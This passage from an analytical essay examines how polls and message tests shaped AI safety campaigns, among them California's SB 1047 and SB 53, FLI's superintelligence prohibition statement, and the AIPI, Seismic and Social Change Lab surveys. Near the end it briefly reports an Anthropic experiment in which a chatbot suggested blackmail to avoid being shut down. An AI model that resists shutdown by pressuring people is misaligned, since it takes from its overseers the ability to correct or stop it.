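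Support for the bill's side was lower in later questions. When Colson and Ball asked whose arguments people agreed with more, 54 percent chose the supporters and 28 percent the opponents. When the question named prominent people and groups on each side, the figures were 48 and 33 percent. Agreement with supporters fell from 61 to 50 percent among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans. The critics named included Pelosi and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, so some Democrats may have followed their party's leaders. But the question also introduced arguments about vague language and costs to startups, which could have lowered support too. AIPI's headline used the first question, which had the widest gap. A campaign that wanted to report the results honestly could have given the range from 48 to 62 percent.

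### How supporters used the numbers

On 23 July, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, republished AIPI's first poll in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the poll showed that opponents' efforts to discredit popular measures had "little impact". A single poll cannot show that, because there is no earlier result with the same wording to compare it with. The only earlier poll on the bill, Binder's, had asked a friendlier question and found 18 points more support.

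In its next poll, AIPI asked voters about several amendments that Anthropic, an AI company, had requested. Sixty-nine percent said that the bill should enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17 percent agreed with what AIPI called Anthropic's framework, in which companies would be liable only after a catastrophe. This wording presented the choice as one between preventing a disaster and paying for it. Fifty-six percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16 percent wanted to remove it. AIPI also asked whether companies could redact parts of their published safety protocols, a subject few voters can have had an opinion on beforehand. Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill without the companies' changes.

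When the bill passed its final vote in late August, Senator Scott Wiener used polls as one argument among several. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office, claimed that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming support from both parties, and that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. AIPI's July poll found support among 64 percent of tech workers and 59 percent of all voters. That gap could be due to chance, because tech workers were only part of the sample and their margin of error was larger than the whole poll's five points.

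After the bill went to Newsom, supporters used polls to press him to sign it. Economic Security Project Action published its national result on 18 September. Supporters asked social media creators to film videos urging the governor to sign, and gave them the line that 80 percent of Americans supported this "common-sense regulation". That claim was broader than the YouGov poll, which had asked registered voters whether Newsom should sign. Most of those voters lived outside California and could not vote for its governor.

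Binder's 77 percent figure was used the longest. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind the bill, alongside unions and researchers. By then the poll was four months old and Wiener had amended the bill heavily. The joint poll was two weeks old and had found 62 percent. People who tell a pollster that they like a proposal also haven't joined a coalition. The sponsors had better evidence of active support in the more than 4,000 people who called the governor's office in September.

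### Did polling change the bill or its message?

There is little sign that polls shaped the bill. Wiener first outlined AI safety legislation in September 2023. Two months later, AIPI and Encode Justice polled Californians about AI, and in AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, Colson urged the legislature to lead on the issue. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters and a New York Times report, traced Wiener's interest to conversations with people worried about AI and credited the sponsors with many of the details. It did not attribute any provision to a poll.

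The clearest test of the polls' influence came in August. AIPI had reported that voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, but ten days after the poll's fieldwork ended, Wiener removed the division from the bill, along with the penalty for perjury. Bustamante attributes the amendments to industry advice. They helped Wiener in a way that a poll could not, because Anthropic published a letter saying that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", which was useful when Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

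The sponsors' language is a better clue to whether they used the poll's results. Binder's questionnaire gave "disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons" as examples of catastrophic harm. On the day of the veto, Sunny Gandhi, a vice president at Encode Justice, warned of the same three harms in the same order and almost the same words. The sponsors evidently shared a stock description of the bill. But Binder's published summary does not compare this description with any other, so it does not show that these examples worked best. The sponsors may also have written the description before they hired Binder and given it to him. No one involved has said that the poll led them to choose it, so this is not a documented case of the poll being used.

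### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to MPR News (2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill could hold back innovation. Fortune's (2024) report on the veto mentioned the YouGov poll, along with the support of more than a hundred Hollywood stars and OpenAI's opposition.

Supporters concluded that money had outweighed public opinion. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* accused the governor of ignoring his constituents. Lovely blamed industry pressure and thought Pelosi's statement had probably been the death blow, while Astral Codex Ten pointed to the investor Ron Conway, a major donor to Newsom. These accounts come from the losing side and include no testimony from the governor's office. Kohler and Klaus blamed part of the conflict on the original draft,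 whose perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language worried open-source developers.

AIPI's July poll suggests another reason why the numbers had so little influence. Although 59 percent supported the bill, only 47 percent wanted their state representatives to vote for it, and 38 percent were unsure. Asked how a representative's support for the bill would affect their own vote, 47 percent said it would make no difference, 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for the representative, and 16 percent said less likely. AIPI left these answers out of its press release, which did acknowledge that AI was less salient to voters than other issues. The question was about legislators, but a governor could reasonably expect that few voters would punish him for rejecting the bill.

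The opponents needed far less polling. The Chamber's is the only known poll on their side, and they relied mainly on people whom Newsom had reason to listen to. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him for a veto, and so did a group of trade associations and think tanks listed in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. (Chamber of Progress is a tech industry group, separate from the California Chamber of Commerce.)

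It is harder to say whether polls helped in the legislature. After describing the joint poll, Astral Codex Ten wrote that the bill had passed fairly smoothly because of "considerations like these", but that poll came two weeks after the final vote. The Senate first approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, while Binder was still interviewing people. After a summer of favourable polls, the Senate passed the amended version by 30 votes to 9.

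### SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. Wiener had promoted SB 1047 as a way to protect society from cyberattacks, weapons and "automated crime". In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, his office led with transparency and the balance between risks and benefits, and stressed that the new bill created no new liability for harm caused by AI. Warnings of catastrophic damage still appeared, but lower down and mostly in quotes from scientists and the expert working group that Newsom had set up after the veto.

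Some of the new wording reflects differences between the bills. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for failing to take precautions, while SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose what they are doing, so "transparency" is accurate. The office also took the phrase "trust, but verify" from the working group's report. Kohler and Klaus had already used that phrase for SB 1047's approach and recommended keeping it. Ball had suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and on a Lawfare podcast he called transparency about safety plans a good idea.

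The office's release bases its argument on the recommendations of the governor's own experts, which Newsom would have found harder to dismiss than a survey. It cites no poll. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* also traces SB 53 to the veto and the working group, and reports that Wiener thanked Newsom for working with him to refine the bill. Neither account attributes the change in language to a message test.

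## What part did polling play in the demand to prohibit superintelligence?

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, the polling firm Bryson Gillette began interviewing US adults for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI was preparing a much stronger demand than the disclosure rules in California's new law. On 22 October it published the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a prohibition, and released the poll with it.

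### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, FLI demanded a six-month pause that would have interrupted work under way on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The call was largely ignored, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025).

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose a law, a deadline or a ban on any technology, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran three of the leading AI companies, signed it.

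The 2025 statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". These two conditions replaced the six-month limit in the 2023 pause letter. The target also changed, from the next generation of models to systems that could outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which nobody had built. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

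The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, placed the statement between the two earlier ones, because it asks for more than treating AI risk as a priority but would not stop ordinary AI development. He signed it, although he had declined to sign the pause letter, which he thinks did lasting harm. He says opponents spent years using that letter to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, as if they all wanted an immediate pause. That would be a good reason, unrelated to polling, to avoid the word "pause", though FLI is not known to have given it.

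### The poll released with the statement

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superhuman AI is close to what the statement calls superintelligence.

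Respondents were also told in the description that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or even weeks, and that proponents promised "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks". They then rated particular benefits and risks. Sixty-seven percent thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. If the questionnaire followed the order of the pollster's report, people rated these reasons before saying whether anyone should develop the technology. That order does not obviously favour FLI, because they had considered both sides.

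*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) highlights the survey's findings that 64 percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported what the institute called the status quo.

The 64 percent combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 percent thought it should be developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. (The article discloses that FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Adding the two answers is reasonable in support of the statement, because both groups oppose building superhuman AI now, but a campaign for a permanent ban could count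 on only the 30 percent. For expert-level AI, 17 percent said it should never be developed and 40 percent wanted a halt until it was proven safe.

FLI says 64 percent wanted to wait for "scientific agreement" that superhuman AI was safe and controllable, and mentions the people who said "never" as if they were not already included in that figure. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), presents the figure the same way. FLI's website now dates the release to March 2026. Neither Bryson Gillette's definition of the 64 percent group nor Transformer's account of the poll answer mentions scientists, so FLI's paraphrase makes the answer sound more like the prohibition statement than it was.

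Support was also 64 percent on another question in the survey, about an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Axios reported this result, while Fortune (2025) reported the one on superintelligence. Both articles were accurate, but a reader of both could easily think they described the same question.

Seventy-three percent of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12 percent opposed it, while 64 percent supported an immediate pause. Respondents rated each approach separately and could support several. Because 73 and 64 add up to 137, at least 37 percent must have supported both. Some may have wanted a pause followed by slow development. The ratings do not show which approach they would have picked if they had to choose.

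Five percent of respondents wanted superhuman AI developed "as quickly as possible". The president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Max Tegmark, presented this result in the press release as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim is literally defensible, but the 95 percent includes about 11 percent who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and 16 percent whom the pollster classed as ambiguous. Only 64 percent gave an answer that resembled the statement demanding a prohibition.

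Describing the 5 percent as supporters of the status quo is harder to defend, since "normal business processes" describes how companies were developing AI at least as well as "as quickly as possible" does. Support for unrestricted development was also higher in the separate ratings. Among the 15 percent of respondents who knew least about AI, 39 percent supported it, and those supporters alone make up nearly 6 percent of the full sample.

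FLI also emphasised that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. Seventy-two percent of the high-knowledge group opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of the low-knowledge group. However, Bryson Gillette measured knowledge by asking what AI can already do, and counted deceiving humans and acting to avoid shutdown as correct answers. Anyone who believed that AI systems misbehave would have scored higher, so the score partly measures worry. People who described themselves as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

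### Did the poll choose the wording?

Apart from the timing, nothing in the record suggests that FLI used the poll to choose between versions of the statement. Interviewing ended 17 days before the launch, which left time to do so, but Bryson Gillette's report describes no such comparison. The press release says only that FLI released the poll "concurrently", and Fortune describes the polling as "conducted alongside" the letter. FLI also believed its survey was the first large public one on attitudes to this kind of AI, so if an earlier test guided the wording, FLI must have kept it private.

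The survey results gave little reason to choose a prohibition. Slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular option at 73 percent, while an immediate pause and a conditional halt to superhuman AI each got 64 percent. Because those two tied, the poll gave no reason to replace the 2023 demand for a pause with the 2025 demand for a prohibition.

Some evidence suggests that the wording came from negotiation with signatories. A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a post by Ishual and others about a different statement, wrote that they had been secretly circulating FLI's text for some time, and thought FLI had secured some major signatories before the text reached them. This is one person's impression, and it does not establish that the text was final before polling began. But it fits the way open letters usually work, because a letter that leading scientists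 refuse to sign is not much use, however well it polls. Ishual's post lists objections from researchers who agreed with a ban but declined to sign. Two were that they would not support a "permanent ban" and that the text had no clear mechanism for lifting it, and FLI's two conditions address both.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, similarly guessed that FLI had included the "until proven safe" part as a compromise to make it more appealing to sceptics. If so, it failed with Dean Ball, who had co-written the joint poll on SB 1047. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the condition because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. He also argued that only a global body with enormous power could enforce such a policy. thezvi, who reports the exchange, doubts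 that Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban.

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark explained that the statement leaves its terms loose because raising awareness was a key goal, and that the detailed wording of laws should come later, once there is political will to ban unsafe superintelligence. He does not attribute the statement's wording to a survey.

On this evidence, the poll played a supporting role. That role was unusual, though, because one of the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition was strong public "buy-in". The pollster sorted respondents into people who were "bought in", "ambiguous" or "not bought in". The result showed that the condition had not been met, and the press release cited the poll when it said that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. The shared vocabulary suggests that the survey and the statement were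 planned together.

The requirement for strong public buy-in gives future pollsters some influence over when a prohibition could end. The statement does not say what share of the public would count as strong buy-in, which public it means, or who would poll it. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said in the press release that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and that FLI had. FLI's poll surveyed 2,000 people in one country. A commenter on thezvi's post worried that the prohibition would last more or less forever, because no technology from fire to mobile phones had ever met both of the statement's conditions for ending a prohibition.

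### Why a prohibition can win one question and lose the next

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, respondents preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban. The table lists both results alongside FLI's and those from the survey's other questions about stopping AI development.

| Survey and question | Supported stopping | Opposed it or chose the alternative |
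|---|---|---|
| FLI: superhuman AI should never be developed | 30% | Not comparable |
| FLI: never, or only after confirmation that it is controllable and safe | 64% | 16% bought in, 16% ambiguous |
| AIPI: companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control (agree or disagree) | 82% | 8% |
| AIPI: temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
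| AIPI: ban on systems more powerful than today's, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| AIPI: ban on a local data centre, or one with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| AIPI: ban on a local data centre, or one with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

The fall from 63 to 21 percent probably came mostly from the change in the alternative offered to voters. The wording of the ban hardly changed, so a preference for temporary bans over permanent ones cannot explain much of the fall, even though AIPI's report calls the losing option "an outright ban" and describes the winning one as explicitly temporary.

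The questions about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, isolate this effect. AIPI worded the ban identically in both and changed only the alternative. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted a ban. When it was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules, support for the ban fell by 19 points. Even if AIPI put each version to only half its sample, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points. The second alternative also included help for workers, such as retraining, so some of the drop may have come from people who cared more about jobs than about AI safety.

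About a third of the people who supported the data-centre ban seem to have done so because the only other option was no rules at all. This probably happened even more with the ban on advanced AI. Someone worried about AI who can only choose between stopping it and leaving it alone may well choose to stop it. If standards are also an option, the same person can act on that worry without giving up any benefits they expect from AI.

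AIPI's wording also favored the standards option, which said that companies would have to prevent their most advanced models from being used to make biological weapons or from evading human control. The option therefore offered voters the main protection a ban is meant to provide, without a ban. The two camps disagree about whether any standard could achieve this. According to Hardin's press release, leading experts do not know how to control superintelligence, and in it Bengio calls for scientific work on how to design systems that cannot harm people. On that view, AIPI's question offered a safety measure that does not exist yet. Supporters of standards can reply that the question concerned systems that companies could build soon, and that rules can require a company to stop when it can't meet them.

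The 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which is in effect a conditional prohibition. Democrats and Republicans supported it almost equally, at 84 and 83 percent. The ban that got 21 percent applied to anything more powerful than today's systems, while this statement applies only to AI smarter than humans and requires companies to prove that they have control. It was also presented without a rival position. AIPI changed all of these at once, so the survey can't show how much each contributed to the higher support.

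The answers are consistent, because a voter can believe that companies should prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it and also expect mandatory standards to make them do so. FLI would mislead readers if it cited the 82 percent as support for its condition without mentioning that most of the same respondents rejected a ban when offered another way to get safeguards. AIPI would be equally misleading if it suggested that voters who chose standards were content for companies to go ahead without control.

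AIPI slightly overstated its result on data centres. It reported that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures appear to come from a question that asked people to choose between a regulated data centre and an unregulated one, so people who wanted neither could not say so. When a ban was an option, 47 percent chose the regulated data centre.

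Opponents may also interpret a conditional prohibition as an unconditional one. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called FLI's statement a "Stop AI" letter. In the press release, another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Tegmark said experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence. When supporters describe the same demand in both ways, opponents can more easily pick the less popular description.

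### The claim that "standards" outperforms "ban" by 9 to 20 points

Safe to Say, an independent project that publishes free briefings on how to talk about AI governance, has given AI communicators more specific advice about the word "ban". Its briefing *The other side tests its messaging. You should too* claims that in a study of 60,000 people, changing "ban" to "standards" shifted support by 9 to 20 points. *The other side tested their message. Here’s what that costs you* repeats the figure in the middle of advice about AI. Neither briefing gives the study's subject, so readers could easily assume it was AI.

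The evidence behind Safe to Say's recommendations is about climate change. Its methodology page, *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how*, says that the evidence comes from the Potential Energy Coalition, a nonprofit marketing firm that tests climate messages. The Institute for Public Relations gives the sample as 57,968 people in 23 countries, surveyed online between June and August 2023, which roughly matches the "60,000+ across 23 countries" that Safe to Say cites.

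The finding also covered more than a swap between two words. According to The Hill's *Broad global majorities support urgent climate action*, the researchers compared messages that suggested limitations, such as mandates, bans or phaseouts, with messages that did not. Support for the limiting messages was often 9 points lower and in extreme cases up to 20 points lower. Safe to Say presented the common result and the extreme one as a range for a single word. Neither The Hill's article nor the Institute for Public Relations' summary mentions a test that replaced "ban" with "standards".

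In the gas-stove example in The Hill's article, 54 percent of respondents agreed with banning gas stoves and 70 percent with making people replace them with electric ones. About three quarters agreed that, as better technologies become available, "we should require their use in all new buildings and construction". The last two wordings drew much more support than the ban, but the policies also differ, since a rule for new buildings leaves existing stoves alone. The most popular wording included "require", so a mandate did not put most respondents off when it was tied to better technology.

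People in the study also disliked limits in general but liked limits on pollution from fossil fuels, an exception that bears on AI. Unlike a ban on gas stoves, a prohibition on superintelligence would take away nothing that people have at home, and campaigners could present it as a limit on a hazard. The climate results cannot show whether voters would see it that way. If they did, the word "ban" might reduce support less than it did in the climate study. If they thought a ban would take away the chatbots and software they already use, it might reduce support more.

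Later climate research is consistent with the 2023 study. According to the Rockefeller Foundation (2026), the Potential Energy Coalition published a guide in June 2026 based on more than 83,000 adults in six countries. Sustainability Online's *Public support for climate action remains strong across G7 countries* reports that support fell when messages focused on bans, mandates, disruption or "net zero". This strengthens the case for avoiding "ban" in climate campaigns, but it is not direct evidence about AI.

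Safe to Say's own tests cannot fill the gap, because no people take part in them. *Who builds this — and why* explains that Safe to Say uses AI models to simulate the reactions of 17 kinds of policymaker, journalist and member of the public. It fairly describes this as a screening tool rather than a way to predict what people will think. But the simulated reactions could well repeat what the written advice on framing already says about "ban", so they should not count as separate evidence.

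The worked example in Safe to Say changes the demand as well as the wording. The original text complains that AI companies have spent $175 million on political action committees and asks for a ban on "this kind of spending". The revised text mentions the same spending but asks instead for AI to meet safety standards, as other industries do. Safe to Say says that the core facts never changed and only the frame did. The facts did stay the same, but a group that wanted to restrict political spending would now be campaigning for something else.

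A group that wants to prohibit superintelligence would face the same problem. AIPI's 66 to 21 result doesn't show whether the wording matters, because its two options were different policies. To test the wording, a pollster would have to describe one policy in two ways. Half the sample might read that the government should ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and the other half that a safety standard should stop anyone from building it until then. Safe to Say cites no such test on an AI policy. It is not known whether any campaign chose "standards" because of the paper's advice.

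### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" used a softer verb than "pause" or "prohibit". To pace something is to control its speed, so the word can appeal both to people who want AI development to slow down a little and to people who want it to slow down a lot. No poll, focus group or other message test is known to have informed the choice. The closest candidate is FLI's 2025 survey, in which 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause. But the survey did not offer respondents the word "pace", and nobody connected with the letter is known to have cited the survey as the reason for choosing it.

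## Why did campaigns turn to children and jobs?

In 2025 and 2026, several campaigners mentioned the dangers to children or jobs before extinction. People who recommend this order usually cite two message tests, one published by the Seismic Foundation and two partners in November 2025 and a British trial published by Social Change Lab in March 2026. Neither test can have started the turn to children, because opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws were already using child safety as a central argument in May 2025.

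### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. The ban would have covered state rules on chatbots, and probably laws about catastrophic risk such as SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

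Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that publishes media ratings and advice for families, was one of the ban's leading opponents. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports a survey of 1,022 voters, released with the polling firm Echelon Insights on 29 May. Earlier that month, the nonprofit had led a coalition of 77 organisations in asking congressional leaders to reject the ban. The demand came before the published numbers, so this was a supporting poll. The nonprofit also did not need message testing to decide to talk about children, since it has always worked on children's issues.

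| What voters responded to | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 59% | 50% |
| Agreed that Congress should not stop states from regulating, because that could roll back protections for kids and teens | 70% | 68% |
| Agreed that AI is exciting but risky, and that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% | 78% |

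Agreement with the statement about children was 11 points higher than opposition to the ban among all voters, and 18 points higher among Republicans. These gaps don't measure the effect of mentioning children, because the questions had different formats. Nineteen percent of Republicans had neither supported nor opposed the ban, and some of them may have agreed with the statement only because it gave a reason. But the ban's opponents needed votes in a Republican-controlled Senate, and a lobbyist could now cite the 68 percent of Republican voters who agreed with the statement instead of the 50 percent who opposed the ban.

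Echelon also asked voters to choose between protecting young people from online dangers and generally avoiding regulation for the sake of growth. Protection won by 86 percent to 7, but few politicians would defend the other option as it was worded. Ninety-three percent were concerned about children seeing highly sexualised AI-generated content, although a voter could share that concern and still prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. The most useful result for lobbying may have been one unrelated to children: 52 percent said the ban made them less likely to support the whole budget bill, compared with 15 percent who said more likely. Republican leaders wanted the bill much more than they wanted the ban.

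In the days before the Senate voted, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety. She then withdrew her support, saying the text could still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives, and proposed an amendment to drop the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

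Child safety was therefore one of the reasons that the senator behind the amendment gave in public. That doesn't show that the poll influenced her, because she had sponsored legislation on children's online safety since 2022. The lopsided vote is also weak evidence of the poll's influence, because Cruz himself voted to drop the ban once the compromise had collapsed. Republican governors and a large group of state attorneys general had also objected that the ban would take away states' powers. Child safety probably gave conservatives who were already uneasy about the ban a reason to reject the compromise.

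### What the Seismic test measured

The Seismic Foundation is a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which people at Seismic wrote with co-authors from the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that campaigns should open with harms that people can relate to their own lives. The argument starts from a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries that Seismic carried out in June 2025. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment, but when asked about particular effects of AI, 57 percent were concerned about jobs and 60 percent about relationships.

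The message test followed on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 respondents in the United States. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything highly. It also produces a lot of data, with each message appearing about 3,500 times.

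Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

A MaxDiff score is relative, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. A theme scores zero when respondents pick its messages as best and worst equally often. The test had no control group, and nobody signed a petition or wrote to a representative. Respondents chose the messages they thought would make them more likely to act, which people are not always good at predicting. The paper's abstract says jobs and children have "the highest potential to mobilize people", but the test showed only that these messages beat the others in a comparison.

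Each theme had only three messages, so its average also depends heavily on each one. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme, which averaged about zero without it. The messages were similar in length, but three sentences about extinction can't represent every way of talking about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues overstate one result in their abstract, where they call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the body of the paper, it ranks worst or second worst for most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, which matters for campaigns aimed at students.

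The results for children were the most consistent, with all three messages doing about equally well. The theme appealed especially to women and to people over 65 with adult children, and people without children ranked it second. This makes children a fairly safe choice for a campaign that can't afford to test many drafts. Jobs are less certain despite their higher score. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a lot about work but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

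The timing of the test probably helped the children's theme. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, whose deaths by suicide the press had linked to AI chatbots. Raine's case became national news in August 2025, two months before the test. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* includes Google search data in which interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters and the UK's safety summit, then rose with the news about Raine. The researchers warn that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting activism. But the data fit the idea that news coverage had already made children the most vivid example of harm from AI, and that the test results reflected this.

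### What Social Change Lab measured

In a June 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, written before it had any data on AI, Social Change Lab listed grievances first among five factors that decide whether a movement catches on, and described anger as the most obvious one. Its later Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, sought funding to test messages. The study would divide respondents among eight conditions, covering harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

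Social Change Lab ran the trial in Britain with 3,467 adults, more than twice the number proposed. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a tech founder new to AI safety, gives the main results. The lab registered its plan in advance and randomised the participants, who read about AI harms and then answered questions about their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

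A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm against the strongest one. In that case, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act, and the gap between 58 and 14 can't easily be converted into a difference in signatures. The petition figure covers all participants, so it shows that many people will sign after reading about harms from AI, but not which harm led them to sign.

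The founder is also sometimes inexact about other people's research. In the essay, the founder cites Seismic as finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent over two years, but Seismic's own paper describes that concern as steady at around 60 percent. The order of the harms is probably more reliable than the precise scores.

| Theme | *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (US, October 2025) | Social Change Lab (Britain, March 2026) |
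|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest score | 58 |
| Children | High, and most consistent | Not tested separately |
| Relationships | Not tested separately | 38 |
| Extinction or existential risk | Lowest score | 14 |

Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries. This is their strongest joint result, and they agree on little else. Jobs came first in the American test but far behind the environment in the British one. This may be partly because Americans were worried about inflation and living costs, and partly because the British trial measured more than which message people thought sounded best. The second explanation fits Seismic's focus groups, in which worry about jobs seldom led to political action.

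The case for putting children first rests almost entirely on the American test. The founder argues that children would have done much better than the 38 points for relationships, citing figures on American teenagers who use AI companions and on parents' fears. This is plausible, since anger about child safety surged in participants' open answers in the British trial during the week of a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. But Social Change Lab did not randomly assign anyone to read about harm to children as a separate topic, so the trial doesn't show how that topic would have scored.

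Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, which agrees with what Social Change Lab already believed. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between harms, because the organisation could randomly assign what people read but not how angry they felt. People who were already inclined to sign petitions may also be quicker to anger.

A campaign that chose its message by test scores alone would now be talking about water and electricity. Environmental harm is an awkward subject for groups whose main fear is loss of control, because a data centre with clean power and a closed cooling system could still train a dangerous model. Jobs and children may also seem closer to what these groups want regulated, which is how AI systems behave. If that is why campaigners preferred them, their aims limited the choice of message before any test result could.

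### Did the results change what campaigns put out?

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, has the most detailed reporting on sponsored messages. It describes the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced content creators. Fellows had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, but they could choose which danger to cover. Workplace automation and the risk of catastrophe both counted.

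Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly discusses AI on TikTok in terms of work and jobs. She said she chose this approach because of her audience, and didn't mention a message test. About 70 percent of her viewers are women, and many are in Africa or the African diaspora. She said they may be feeling the effects of AI in a completely different way from people in San Francisco.

Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, changed his wording because of how an audience responded. His video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, did poorly at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a less prominent detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is a documented use of audience data but not a controlled test, because Spartz tried the titles one after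 the other and other things could have boosted the video in between. The response also led him to emphasise a more lethal threat, the opposite of what Seismic advised.

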